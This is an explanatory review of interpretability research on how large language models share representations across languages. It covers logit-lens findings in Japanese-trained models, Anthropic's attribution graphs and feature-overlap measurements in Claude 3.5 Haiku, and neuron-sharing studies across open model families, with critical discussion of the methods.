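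Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, looked more closely at Japanese by comparing three models. All three have 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and latents of the same width, so size can't explain any difference between them. Only 0.10% of Llama-2-13B's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

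Japanese words often consist of several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave to each token. They used 166 words in the same kinds of task as Wendler's team. The Japanese cloze prompts don't require English, but Llama-2 still went through it. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to Japanese as well. In LLM-jp, Japanese dominated the middle layers and English was nearly absent.

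Neither Japanese model saw much French or Chinese in its Japanese-focused training. When LLM-jp produced Chinese, its middle layers gave much more probability to Japanese than to English. When it produced French, they gave more to English. The researchers conclude that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the target language in its middle layers.

Chinese and Japanese share many characters, which may partly explain that. The researchers looked for words written differently in the two languages, but their example pair, "原則" and "原则" (principle), has the same first character. Swallow also broke the rule in translations between French and Chinese, where its middle layers gave more probability to Japanese when the target was French. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some French-Chinese word pairs in its training text are the cause, but say that this is hard to verify.

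They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the school year starts. The middle layers gave answers that fitted the culture of the model's dominant language, and later layers moved towards the culture of the language in use. The set of questions was small, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, the middle layers carry assumptions from the dominant language, and not only English or Japanese spellings of neutral concepts.

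Newer models are not necessarily trained on a more balanced mix of languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that English makes up 92.3% of Llama 3.1's training text, slightly more than for Llama 2. If training text determines which language a model's middle layers lean towards, later Llama models should lean towards English at least as much as Llama 2. The same paper lists the training text of the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 as 63.4% English and 36.4% Japanese. Its middle layers should therefore lean more towards English than those of its predecessor, which was trained on half English and half Japanese text. This would be easy to check.

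### Grammar that several languages share

The mix of languages in the training text seems to have much less effect on how much the languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built to support 23 languages, for this contrast. The overlap between languages was largely the same in both.

To find the features to compare, they trained a simple classifier on the latents of layer 16, the middle of the model, for each grammatical category (such as plural number or past tense) in each language. They then estimated each sparse-autoencoder feature's contribution to the classifier's score by multiplying the change in the feature's activity by the slope of the score. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

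When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, Llama-3's accuracy fell to an average of 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features still lowered accuracy to 64%, so most of the drop comes from a small set of features that serve many languages. The shared features are fairly specific to their category. On average, two categories have only 13.9% of their shared features in common, though singular and masculine, which languages often mark with the same word ending, have 40.6% in common.

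A classifier can extract information from a latent that the model itself may not use, so the researchers also changed single features while Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a feature, such as the one for past tense, to a multiple of its highest observed activity and checked whether the translation changed accordingly. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and it seldom changed the other categories. For some categories, one feature was often not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength for each category and language, and some edits produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

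The sparse autoencoders may make feature sharing across languages look more common than it is. The researchers trained them on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they are unlikely to have learned features that English never activates. The researchers checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct the model's activations on other languages, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

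These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Schut and colleagues, who think they do because small grammatical words seldom went through English in two of their models. The logit lens shows only words in the vocabulary, and a category such as "plural" isn't a word that a model would be about to write. A model can write French "du" without "of" showing up in the logit lens and still depend on a feature for masculine singular that it also uses in Spanish and German.

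### An experiment that would separate them

Most of these findings fit all three views. In models trained mostly on English, English words are readable in the middle layers, at least through the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues showed in 2026 that other methods find less English in the same latents. Equivalent texts have similar latents across languages, and changes to the latents computed in one language often work in another. Training on different text can change which language the latents lean towards. The training-language view is compatible with the shared-concept view, since a common space could lean towards Chinese in Baichuan-2 and towards English in Llama.

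The remaining dispute is whether the model needs the English word as an intermediate step. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may have a universal concept but not use it when writing, and that free writing differs from tasks with one correct token. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither settles this.

Words that English merges would make a good test of whether models translate through English. German "wissen" and "kennen" both become "know" in English, while French keeps them apart as "savoir" and "connaître". One could move the middle-layer latent of "kennen" into a prompt that asks for French, as Dumas and colleagues did with "book". If the model passes through the English word, it should often confuse the two French verbs and do better on pairs that English also keeps apart. If it works from a shared concept, it should make about the same number of mistakes on both kinds of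 pair.

Another test would remove the English word. While the model translates "fleur" into Chinese, one could subtract the part of its middle latents that points towards the output vector for "flower". A separate run would subtract an equally large part that points towards the German "Blume". If only removing "flower" ruins the Chinese answer, the model depends on English. A small drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the subtraction would also remove part of a shared concept that leans towards English. In Baichuan-2, the corresponding test would remove the Chinese word during a translation between two other languages. In the three sizes of Llama-2, the drop in accuracy would measure how much each model depends on English, which the probability curves alone can't do.

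## What did Anthropic measure in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model?

Lindsey and colleagues measured how much of a model's activity on a text in one language, such as French, reappears on the same text in another, such as Chinese. They did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model to see whether the amount changes with size. The experiments on Llama and similar models reveal little about either question, though they show which words lie closest to a model's latents and that a concept can move from a prompt in one language to one in another. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku answers the question about the opposite of "small" in three languages, which gives some idea of what the shared features do.

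### One question in three languages

The English prompt was *The opposite of "small" is "*, the French one *Le contraire de "petit" est "* and the Chinese one *"小"的反义词是"*. All three end with an opening quotation mark. Haiku's most likely answers were "large", "grand" and "大".

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (find an opposite), an operand (small) and the language of the answer. In the French prompt, the word "contraire" is split into two tokens, "contr" and "aire". Early features combine these tokens and lead to antonym features, which also respond in other languages and are active in the middle layers at the last position of the prompt. The word "petit" activates features for smallness at its own position. Together, the antonym and smallness features lead to features that promote words for "large" in several languages.

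A separate path determines the language of the answer. In the first few layers, some features at the last position respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text, and others to the beginning of a French document. These features activate others that promote "large" in French only, and the model answers "grand". The graphs for English and Chinese have a similar layout but different language features.

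The attribution graphs have a gap at the most interesting step, where the model gets from "opposite" and "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, but the graphs are computed with attention held fixed. The researchers describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method.

Of the 27 multilingual features, 20 were active on all three prompts and 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, but these counts don't estimate how much of the model is multilingual. The researchers picked out these features partly because they responded in many languages, which favours a high first count. The second count depends on the pruning threshold. Pruning keeps the features that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, so a feature just above the cut-off in French and just below it in Chinese isn't counted, even if it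 has nearly the same effect in both.

Three more questions, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, gave similar results. For each question, a small set of features was active in all three languages. These sets made up only 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but 10–58% of the paths to the answer ran through them. The gold question is a weaker test than the others because the answer is "Au" in every language. All four questions come from a researcher's list of cases that worked, so they show that such circuits exist, but not how common they are.

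### Changing one part at a time

If operation, operand and language are separate parts, it should be possible to change one and leave the others alone. The researchers suppressed the features for one part and activated replacements:

| Part changed | Strength (old features, new features) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | −5×, +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
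| Operand: small to hot | −0.5×, +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | −5×, +6× | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

A strength of −5× means Anthropic set a group of features to minus five times its original activity. A strength of +6× means Anthropic set the new group to six times its activity in the prompt it came from.

The replacement features for the operation came from a single English prompt for a synonym of "small". The features for heat also came from an English prompt, with "hot" in place of "small". Both sets worked in French and Chinese too, and the answers came out in the right language. This is the study's best evidence that the shared features have the same effect in every language. They changed the answer in all three languages, whereas a feature could respond in all three and affect the answer in only one.

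The changes also spread through the model roughly as the graphs predicted. After the swap from antonym to synonym, the features that promote "large" fell to between 0 and 20% of their original activity, while features earlier in the circuit did not change.

One weakness of these experiments is that they set features to unusually high strengths. The researchers acknowledge that six times the normal activity is far outside anything the model would produce by itself. The synonym features only took over at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such experiments need exaggerated values because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. That is plausible, since a concept usually has many similar features and the researchers change only some of them. But a feature at six times its normal strength may also have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

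The result is more convincing because the switch happened at about four times normal activity in all three languages, so features taken from an English prompt were about as effective in Chinese as in English. It also helps that changing the operand took only 1.5 times normal activity, which is much closer to ordinary use.

The method also makes some successes too easy to achieve. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an intervention almost automatically confirms the direct link between two features because of how the researchers hold part of the model fixed. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The informative outcome is therefore the model's final word, several steps later, which was right in all nine cases.

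### English as the default output

The middle of the circuit is shared by all three languages, but the end is biased towards English. Lindsey and colleagues found this bias in two places in the connections between features.

The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on an extra step through features such as "say large in French".

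The features for an English quotation mark also promote English "large" indirectly, mainly by suppressing features that would suppress the word. Their direct effect on the features that promote it is weak and mixed. For one English-quotation feature, the strongest negative connection goes to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and demotes them in other languages, above all English.

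An example with invented numbers shows how this makes English the default. Suppose the shared features add 3 points to the score of "large" and 2 to that of "grand", and a Romance-language feature adds 4 points to "grand" and takes 2 from "large". In a French text, that feature is active, so "grand" wins by 6 to 1. In an English text, the quotation mark keeps the feature inactive, and "large" wins by 3 to 2. To answer in English, the model mostly needs the Romance-language feature to be inactive.

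The features for smallness and opposites respond in all three languages, and English has an advantage only when the model turns the result into a word. This is a narrower claim than saying the model works in English. It fits the view that models use shared concepts that lean towards English, and it adds a mechanism for the lean.

The evidence that English is the default is still limited. It comes from the connections around one question, and every language experiment replaced the suppressed features with another language's. A direct test would suppress the French cues without adding another language's features. If English is the default, the answer should then change from "grand" to "large" or "big" more often than to the Chinese word.

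Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether other models have an English default, and whether a model trained more evenly on many languages would have any default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used the same kind of tool on models trained on different mixtures of languages. These models also had nearly identical representations across languages, and turned them into a particular language only in later layers. That makes it less likely that the shared middle of the circuit is peculiar to Haiku.

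### Counting shared features

Four questions can't show how widespread feature sharing is, so the researchers also measured it on paragraphs covering a wide range of topics. They had Claude translate each paragraph into French and Chinese, then recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages at each layer, they calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either.

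Suppose the English version activates 100 features in some layer, the Chinese version activates 120, and 60 features are active in both. The union has 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 features, so the IoU is 60/160 = 0.375.

The baseline was the IoU of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an English paragraph and an unrelated Chinese one activate 100 and 120 features with 20 in common, the IoU is 20/200 = 0.10. In this example, most of the 0.375 IoU for the paragraphs with the same content comes from that shared content.

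The measure is coarse in that it counts a feature as shared if it is active on just one token in each text, however weakly and wherever the tokens are. For example, a feature for whales that is strongly active throughout the English version but weakly active on one token of the Chinese version counts as fully shared.

In both models, the features active in different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and little in the first and last layers. This agrees with the circuit for "small", in which early features assemble French or Chinese tokens and late ones choose a French or Chinese word. Even in the middle layers, most of the features active on either text were apparently active on only one, since the vertical axis of the published graph has marks only up to 0.3.

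Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was greatest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Both models had more overlap for English and French. A plausible reason for the smaller difference there is that even a small model can use the many similar words and sentence structures in those two languages, while sharing between English and Chinese has to rely on meaning. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Chinese is the only one of the three languages unrelated to the others, so the results can't separate the effect of its script from the effects of its grammar or a smaller amount of training text.

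The apparent conflict between this result and what Lim, Aji and Cohn saw in Google's Gemma 2, where languages separated into tighter clusters in the larger model, may arise because the two methods treat a language marker differently. On a map of whole latents, one strong marker can push French and Chinese far apart even if their latents are otherwise the same. In a count of features, the same marker is one feature among hundreds and hardly changes the IoU. A larger model could therefore share more features between languages and also have a stronger marker for each.

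### What "more than twice" refers to

The paper's text gives no number for the difference between the models. Its introduction to the experiments says that multilingual features make up "an increasing fraction of model representations with scale". The discussion claims only that they are more prevalent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reports that shared circuitry increases with model scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku sharing "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" as a smaller model. The post does not specify which language pair or depth this figure refers to, or whether it accounts for the baseline. The factor almost certainly differs among the three pairs, since the gap was smaller for English and French.

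"Proportion of its features" is also a loose description of an IoU. If two texts activate the same number of features and share a proportion s of them, the IoU is s/(2 − s). An IoU of 0.15 therefore means that 26% are shared, and an IoU of 0.30 means that 46% are, so the shared proportion grows by a factor of only 1.8 when the IoU doubles. Both measures are valid, but the claim probably describes overlap on translated paragraphs, not a fraction of everything the model has learnt. "Shared circuitry" is looser still, because the comparison counted active features in the two models, not the steps that led to an answer.

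Anthropic has published little about the smaller model. The graph labels it as an 18-layer model, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the 18-layer research model they used to develop their tools. That model has only had pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Haiku also went through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The smaller model correctly answered 98.6% of 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, compared with 100% for Haiku. The researchers traced how it answered English prompts and a few French ones. Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count or the share of French and Chinese in its training text.

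The researchers compared only two models. Haiku is the larger, but it has also been fine-tuned and may have been trained on more text or a different mixture of languages, and any of these differences could produce more overlap. Even if size is the cause, two models can't show whether the overlap rises steadily, levels off or jumps at some size. "An increasing fraction with scale" is therefore an extrapolation, while the more careful sentence in the discussion describes what the researchers found. Their open questions include how the mechanisms in all their case studies change with scale.

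### Overlap by chance

Overlap can also be higher because more features are active. Suppose that every feature is active on a text with probability p, independently of the others and of the content. It is active on both of two texts with probability p², and on at least one with probability 2p − p². With many features, the IoU is then close to

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The expected IoU is 0.026 when p = 0.05, 0.11 when p = 0.20, and 0.33 when p = 0.50. This increase comes only from more features being active on the same texts, so a model whose features are active more often will score higher even if it shares no more meaning between languages.

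Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 235 active features per token in Haiku with its largest dictionary, compared with 88 in the 18-layer model. But the dictionaries have 30 million and 10 million features, so about 8 in a million features are active in Haiku and 9 in a million in the smaller model. If features were independent and equally frequent, chance overlap would be negligible in both models and slightly lower in Haiku, so this simple form of the objection fails.

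Real features are not equally frequent, though. In a layer with 10,000 features, an average of 500 might be active on a text. If all are equally likely to be active, p is 0.05 and two unrelated texts have an IoU of 0.026. If instead 400 features are active on every text and the other 9,600 account for the remaining 100, two unrelated texts share about 401 of the 599 features active on at least one of them, an IoU of 0.67.

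The baseline of unrelated paragraphs is meant for exactly this problem, because features that are always active raise it too. But it only helps if one uses it. If 100 such features join both texts in the earlier example, the translated pair has 160 features in common out of 260, and the unrelated pair 120 out of 300:

| | Translated paragraphs | Unrelated paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
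| Original example | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| With 100 features that are always active | 0.615 | 0.40 | 0.215 |

The two models have the same number of features that depend on content. But the second appears to share far more between languages if we look only at the IoU of translated paragraphs, and less if we look at the difference from the baseline. Extra features can also lower the IoU. If each text activated 100 additional features at random, with almost none in common, the IoU of the translated pair would fall from 0.375 to 0.17.

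The published graph has a separate baseline for each model, so readers can check that the overlap between translations exceeds chance in both. But the paper doesn't combine the two curves into one corrected number. Comparing how many shared features each model has above its baseline, relative to the features that depend on content, would be more reliable than using the factor in the blog post.

### Two models, two dictionaries

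The dictionaries for the two models differ in more than size:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Kind of text | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |

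The reconstruction error measures how much the features' imitation of the feed-forward parts differs from the original. Lindsey and colleagues used Haiku's 30-million-feature dictionary. For the smaller model, the table is based on the assumption that they also used the largest dictionary.

It's hard to tell which model these differences favour. Larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became less general as the dictionary grew. A feature for smallness might likewise split into one for English texts and one for Chinese texts. Haiku's dictionary is three times as large, so this effect alone would lower Haiku's IoU and make the finding more impressive.

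However, Haiku probably represents many more concepts than the smaller model, so 30 million features may cover a smaller share of them. The larger reconstruction error suggests this. Rare features are the most likely to be missing, and if many of those are specific to Chinese, Haiku will look more multilingual than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoders carry the same risk. Nobody has published a test of whether this happens.

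Splitting is also why Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they detect a lower bound. Two features that are separate in the dictionary may contribute to the same mechanism. This reasoning is fair for one model, but it does not justify comparing two. If the true overlap were 0.4 in both models, and the tool detected 0.3 in one and 0.15 in the other, both measurements would be valid lower bounds, but the difference between them would be an artefact.

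Anthropic could check much of this with the dictionaries of several sizes that Ameisen and colleagues already trained for both models. It could repeat the measurement with each dictionary and compare the models at equal dictionary size, equal proportion of active features and equal reconstruction error. If Haiku scored higher in every comparison, the dictionaries would be an unlikely explanation. Studies that count neurons avoid the problem because they need no dictionary.

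### Longer texts have more overlap

Six months after the original paper, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates* that the IoU of translated texts rises with text length, and they gave two possible explanations.

The overlap might have little to do with meaning. Some features may be weakly active because of uncertainty in the model or an imperfect dictionary, and others may respond to position in the text. These would overlap whatever the texts were about. Alternatively, the model may need some context to represent the content, and that representation may become fuller and more similar across languages as the text goes on. The researchers expected the second explanation to be right but tested it anyway.

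Anthropic compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of their French translations, and did the same for the last sentences. Last sentences are on average no longer than first sentences, so if length or stray activity were responsible for the overlap, it should be similar in both comparisons. In most cases, the last sentences overlapped more. When Anthropic compared unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last ones.

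The second result is evidence against explaining the first by features for the end of a paragraph. Such features would be active in any two last sentences, so they would also raise the overlap between unrelated ones. That overlap was lower in the last sentences, which fits the idea that the model starts a text with general features and then uses topic-specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues had noticed that the same feature is often active on many neighbouring tokens and seems to track the context. By the last sentence, features for the topic of the whole paragraph would thus be active in both languages.

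Meaning may not explain all of the rise in IoU with text length. A feature counts as active if it responds to any token, so a longer text gives each feature more chances. Suppose each feature responds to any given token with probability 0.0001, regardless of the content. In a text of 100 tokens, a feature has about a 1% chance of being active, and two unrelated texts have an expected IoU of 0.005. With 1,000 tokens, the chance is 9.5% and the expected IoU is 0.05. Jermyn and Gurnee removed this effect from their test by comparing single sentences, but it may still contribute to the IoU of whole paragraphs.

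Anthropic published the result in a monthly collection of short notes, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The sentence test used only English and French, the pair for which Haiku's lead was smallest. Nobody has published the same test for Chinese, where the lead was largest.

Given the length effect, the factor of two may depend on how long the paragraphs were, which makes it less meaningful as a single number. The effect also suggests another reason for Haiku's lead. If overlap rises as a model builds a fuller representation of a text, a more capable model should have more overlap simply because it understands the text better, especially in a language the smaller model handles badly. The smaller model might recognise too little of a Chinese paragraph to activate the features it would use for the same content in English.

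One could test this by comparing each English paragraph with an English paraphrase that uses different words. If the smaller model fell as far behind Haiku on the paraphrases as on the translations, its problem would be with meaning in general, and we would learn little about languages from the comparison. If it fell behind only on the French and Chinese translations, the difference would lie in how the two models connect their languages.

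## Do open model families share more between languages as they grow?

Anthropic compared two models and hasn't published the size of either. Alibaba, Meta and Google release open-weight model families in several sizes, so other researchers can make the same comparison with known parameter counts. The largest such study, by Chen and colleagues, found a clear rise in sharing between languages from one generation of models to the next, but this doesn't establish that sharing rises with size. Smaller studies that varied size within one family have conflicting results, and none of their neuron or feature counts clearly increases with size.

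### From one neuron to a score

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. For each language they took 1,000 sentences from OSCAR, a large collection of web text. They count a neuron N as related to a language if

‖LLM(x) − LLM₋N(x)‖ ≥ σ for every sentence x in that language

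Here LLM(x) is the model's output vector for the sentence, LLM₋N(x) is the output with the neuron's parameters set to zero, and σ is a threshold. Suppose σ is 1. If switching off a neuron moves the output by at least 1.3 on all 1,000 French sentences, the neuron is related to French, but it wouldn't be if the output moved by only 0.9 on even one of them.

Neurons related to all six languages are "shared", and a language's other related neurons are "exclusive" to it. The shared neuron ratio compares the sizes of the two groups.

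The ratio doesn't show how much the neurons matter, so the researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They switched off each group of neurons, recorded the rise in perplexity (ΔPPL), and compared the rise per neuron:

importance = (ΔPPL for shared / number shared) ÷ (ΔPPL for exclusive / number exclusive)

Suppose a model has 300 shared neurons and 200 that are exclusive to French. If switching off the shared ones raises French perplexity by 60, that is 0.2 per neuron. If switching off the exclusive ones raises it by 20, that is 0.1 per neuron, and the importance for French is 2. The language agnostic score then combines the languages:

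score = log(1 + average importance over all languages)

An average importance of 2 gives a score of log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Equal importance gives log 2, or about 0.69. When the score is above log 2, Chen and colleagues regard the shared neurons as more than a by-product of overlap between languages, and they take high scores as a sign of "abstract thought".

### Growth between generations

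In most models, the shared and the exclusive language-related neurons each make up roughly 0.3% of all neurons. Switching off either group damaged the models badly, while switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity.

The researchers grouped models of the same series and similar size, such as the three generations of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, and compared each model's ratio with its scores on translated versions of two tests, MMMLU (knowledge questions) and MGSM (school mathematics). Within the groups, models with higher ratios tended to score higher. The average Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.92. The average Spearman correlation, which considers only their order, was 0.88.

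These correlations are weak evidence individually because the groups are small. With three models, two unrelated quantities would have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.92, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Agreement across several groups is stronger evidence than the result from any one group. But the models within each group are roughly the same size, so the correlations provide almost no evidence about the effect of size.

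The importance of the shared neurons also changed between generations. In the Qwen1.5 models and the first Llama with 7 billion parameters, switching off shared neurons did about as much damage as switching off exclusive ones. In the Qwen2.5 models, switching off shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off exclusive ones.

### Size within a generation

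The 20 models do include three size series that could show an effect of size:

| Generation | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 |

Chen and colleagues plotted the ratio and the importance of shared neurons for these models, but drew their trend lines against release date and test scores, not size. They published the results as points in charts, without a table of values. They made no claim about how sharing changes with size within a generation.

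If the descriptions of each series hold for every model in it, shared neurons are about as important as exclusive ones in all Qwen1.5 models and far more important in all Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-0.5B would then depend on shared neurons more than Qwen1.5-7B does, although it is one fourteenth the size. Whatever Alibaba changed between the two generations would therefore matter more than this difference in size.

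The researchers describe the language agnostic score as low in Llama-3.2-1B, medium in Llama-3.2-3B and high in Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the order of the models' sizes. This is the paper's best evidence that the score grows with size, but it is weak. The researchers chose these models to represent low, medium and high scores, so they are not a neutral sample of sizes. The models also come from two releases and differ greatly in ability. Before any extra training, they solved on average 25%, 41% and 49% of the MGSM problems in the five languages other than English.

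### Training only some of the neurons

The researchers chose the three Llama models to test whether the score is useful. They argued that a model with a low score is undertrained and would benefit from training any language-related neurons. For a model with a medium score, training the shared neurons should help most. For a model with a high score, the shared neurons are already well trained, so the exclusive ones should have more room to improve.

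They continued each model's training on 100,000 general documents per language, but changed only the shared neurons, only the exclusive neurons, or an equal number of random ones. The table shows the average change in MGSM scores, in percentage points:

| Model | Shared | Exclusive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.7 | +3.6 | +0.7 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised the score by 4.0 points, while training random ones lowered it by 0.6. In French, for example, training the exclusive neurons added 5.6 points and training the shared ones added only 1.2. The gains on MMMLU were much smaller, at most 1.7 points on average.

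The random control makes it fairly clear that the method finds neurons worth training, but the finer predictions are less certain. MGSM scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per language and a standard error of about 3 points for a score near 50%. Training random neurons raised the 3-billion-parameter model's German score by 6.0 points. Averaging over five languages reduces this noise, but a 2-point difference between shared and exclusive neurons could still be chance. With one model per category, the test can't show whether the score predicts the right neurons to train in other models.

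### What the neuron count leaves out

Chen and colleagues count a neuron only if it matters on every sentence, which excludes most neurons for particular concepts. A neuron for smallness that worked identically in all six languages would be language-independent, but it would count as neither shared nor exclusive because most of the 1,000 sentences have nothing to do with size. Anthropic's comparison of translated paragraphs was designed to detect such concepts, so the two measures could move in different directions without contradicting each other.

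The remaining neurons are ones that almost any text needs. *LangFIR* gives reason to think that many of them have little to do with meaning. It looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a language, then removed those that were also active on every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. This removed nearly all the features, usually leaving fewer than five per language. If neurons behave similarly, many of the shared ones may do general processing that even random tokens require. Switching them off would ruin the model in every language, as one would also expect of neurons for abstract thought. Chen and colleagues could separate the two by repeating their detection on random tokens and removing the neurons it also finds there.

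The threshold σ makes it difficult to compare models of different sizes, because the paper gives no rule for adjusting it to a model's width or the typical length of its latents. Suppose σ is 1 and a neuron's smallest effect is 1.1 in five languages and 0.8 in Swahili. It counts as exclusive in each of the five. In a model where all effects are 1.5 times as large, the same neuron also passes in Swahili and becomes shared, although its relative effects across the languages are the same. Other neurons would cross the threshold for the first time, so the ratio could rise or fall. A fairer rule would select the same proportion of neurons in each model, or divide each effect by the length of the output vector.

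The researchers also used a shortcut, because switching off millions of neurons one at a time would take too long. They measured how much each neuron changes the output of its own layer, not the output of the model. For a feed-forward neuron, this equals

‖a‖ · ‖w‖

where a lists the neuron's activity on each token of the sentence and w contains its output weights. The first factor grows with the number of tokens. If a Thai sentence needs twice as many tokens as its English translation, and the neuron is equally active on all of them, its effect is √2, or 1.4, times as large in Thai. Models in one size series normally cut text into the same tokens, so this probably distorts comparisons between families more than comparisons between sizes.

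One language can dominate the average used in the score. If importance is 1 in five languages and 1,000 in Swahili, the average is 167.5 and the score is 5.1, even though nothing unusual happens in the other five. This can't fully explain the Qwen2.5 results, because Chen and colleagues saw the sharp rise in perplexity in all the languages. But it makes the size of a score hard to interpret.

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reached the opposite conclusion about shared neurons. It introduced the shortcut for feed-forward and attention neurons, and found that neurons important for all tested languages made up only 0.02% of the total. Switching off all the language-specific neurons, including the overlapping ones, lowered scores in languages other than English by 8.0 points but left English scores unchanged. The researchers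 concluded that the overlapping neurons are not language-agnostic and don't serve general reasoning. The later paper could be right about newer models and the earlier one about older models, which would fit the trend between generations. The difference may also come from the choice of languages and thresholds.

Chen and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from testing larger models. Their largest has 9 billion parameters, so they could not have detected a change that begins above that size.

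### Older counts in three size series

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) made the first comparison of neuron sharing at two model sizes in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, and found less sharing in the larger model. They studied XLM-R, an encoder model like mBERT that comes in a base and a large version. For each of 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as gender or tense, they trained a classifier to find the 50 neurons (numbers in the last layer's latent) that best predict the category. On average, two languages had about 20% of these neurons in common.

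They concluded that overlap decreases with model size, and explained this with the same capacity argument that came out of the work on mBERT.

Their table of results is more mixed than this conclusion. It gives the proportion of language pairs whose overlap is larger than chance can explain:

| Category | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 32% | 19% | 378 |
| Person | 25% | 13% | 276 |
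| Tense | 23% | 12% | 325 |
| Number | 51% | 74% | 666 |
| Part of speech | 27% | 70% | 861 |

The proportion was lower in the large model for 11 of the 14 categories, but much higher for number and part of speech, which account for almost half of all the pairs. Over all categories, it rose from about 30% to about 42%. Part of this rise could be an artefact, because the large model's latents have more dimensions, so two random sets of 50 overlap less and a real overlap is easier to detect. The data therefore don't support a simple decline or establish growth.

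Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked at the other end of the scale, the neurons that respond to only one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through all three sizes of Llama-2 and through BLOOM. For each feed-forward neuron, they calculated how often it is active in each of seven languages (six for BLOOM), scaled these numbers p so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

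entropy = −Σ p log p

A neuron that is active only in French has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active in French and Spanish has an entropy of log 2 (0.69), and one that is equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of log 7 (1.95). The researchers called the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy language-specific, if they were active often enough in at least one language. When they switched off the neurons for one language, the model got much worse at that language, but its performance in the others usually changed little.

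They also found that these neurons tended to be specific to one language in the larger models and shared by two or more in the smaller ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons and made 34,527 language assignments, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their language-specific neurons.

This result covers only the most specialised neurons, so it is limited evidence against growth in sharing. It can't show whether language-specific neurons become more or less common as models grow, because the method always selects about 1% of neurons. A larger model could have sharper language markers and still share more concepts, as with Lim, Aji and Cohn's maps of Gemma 2.

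Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, covered the whole range from shared to specific. They gave BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, the same question in ten languages and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active on the last token. "All-shared" neurons are active in every language, "specific" ones in exactly one, and "partial-shared" ones in several but not all. Most neurons are active in none. In the version with 7.1 billion parameters, they also switched off each group and measured accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another:

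| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Accuracy in German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 3.5% |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 40.4% |
| Specific | 3.12% | 41.7% |
| Not active in any language | 76.73% | 31.6% |

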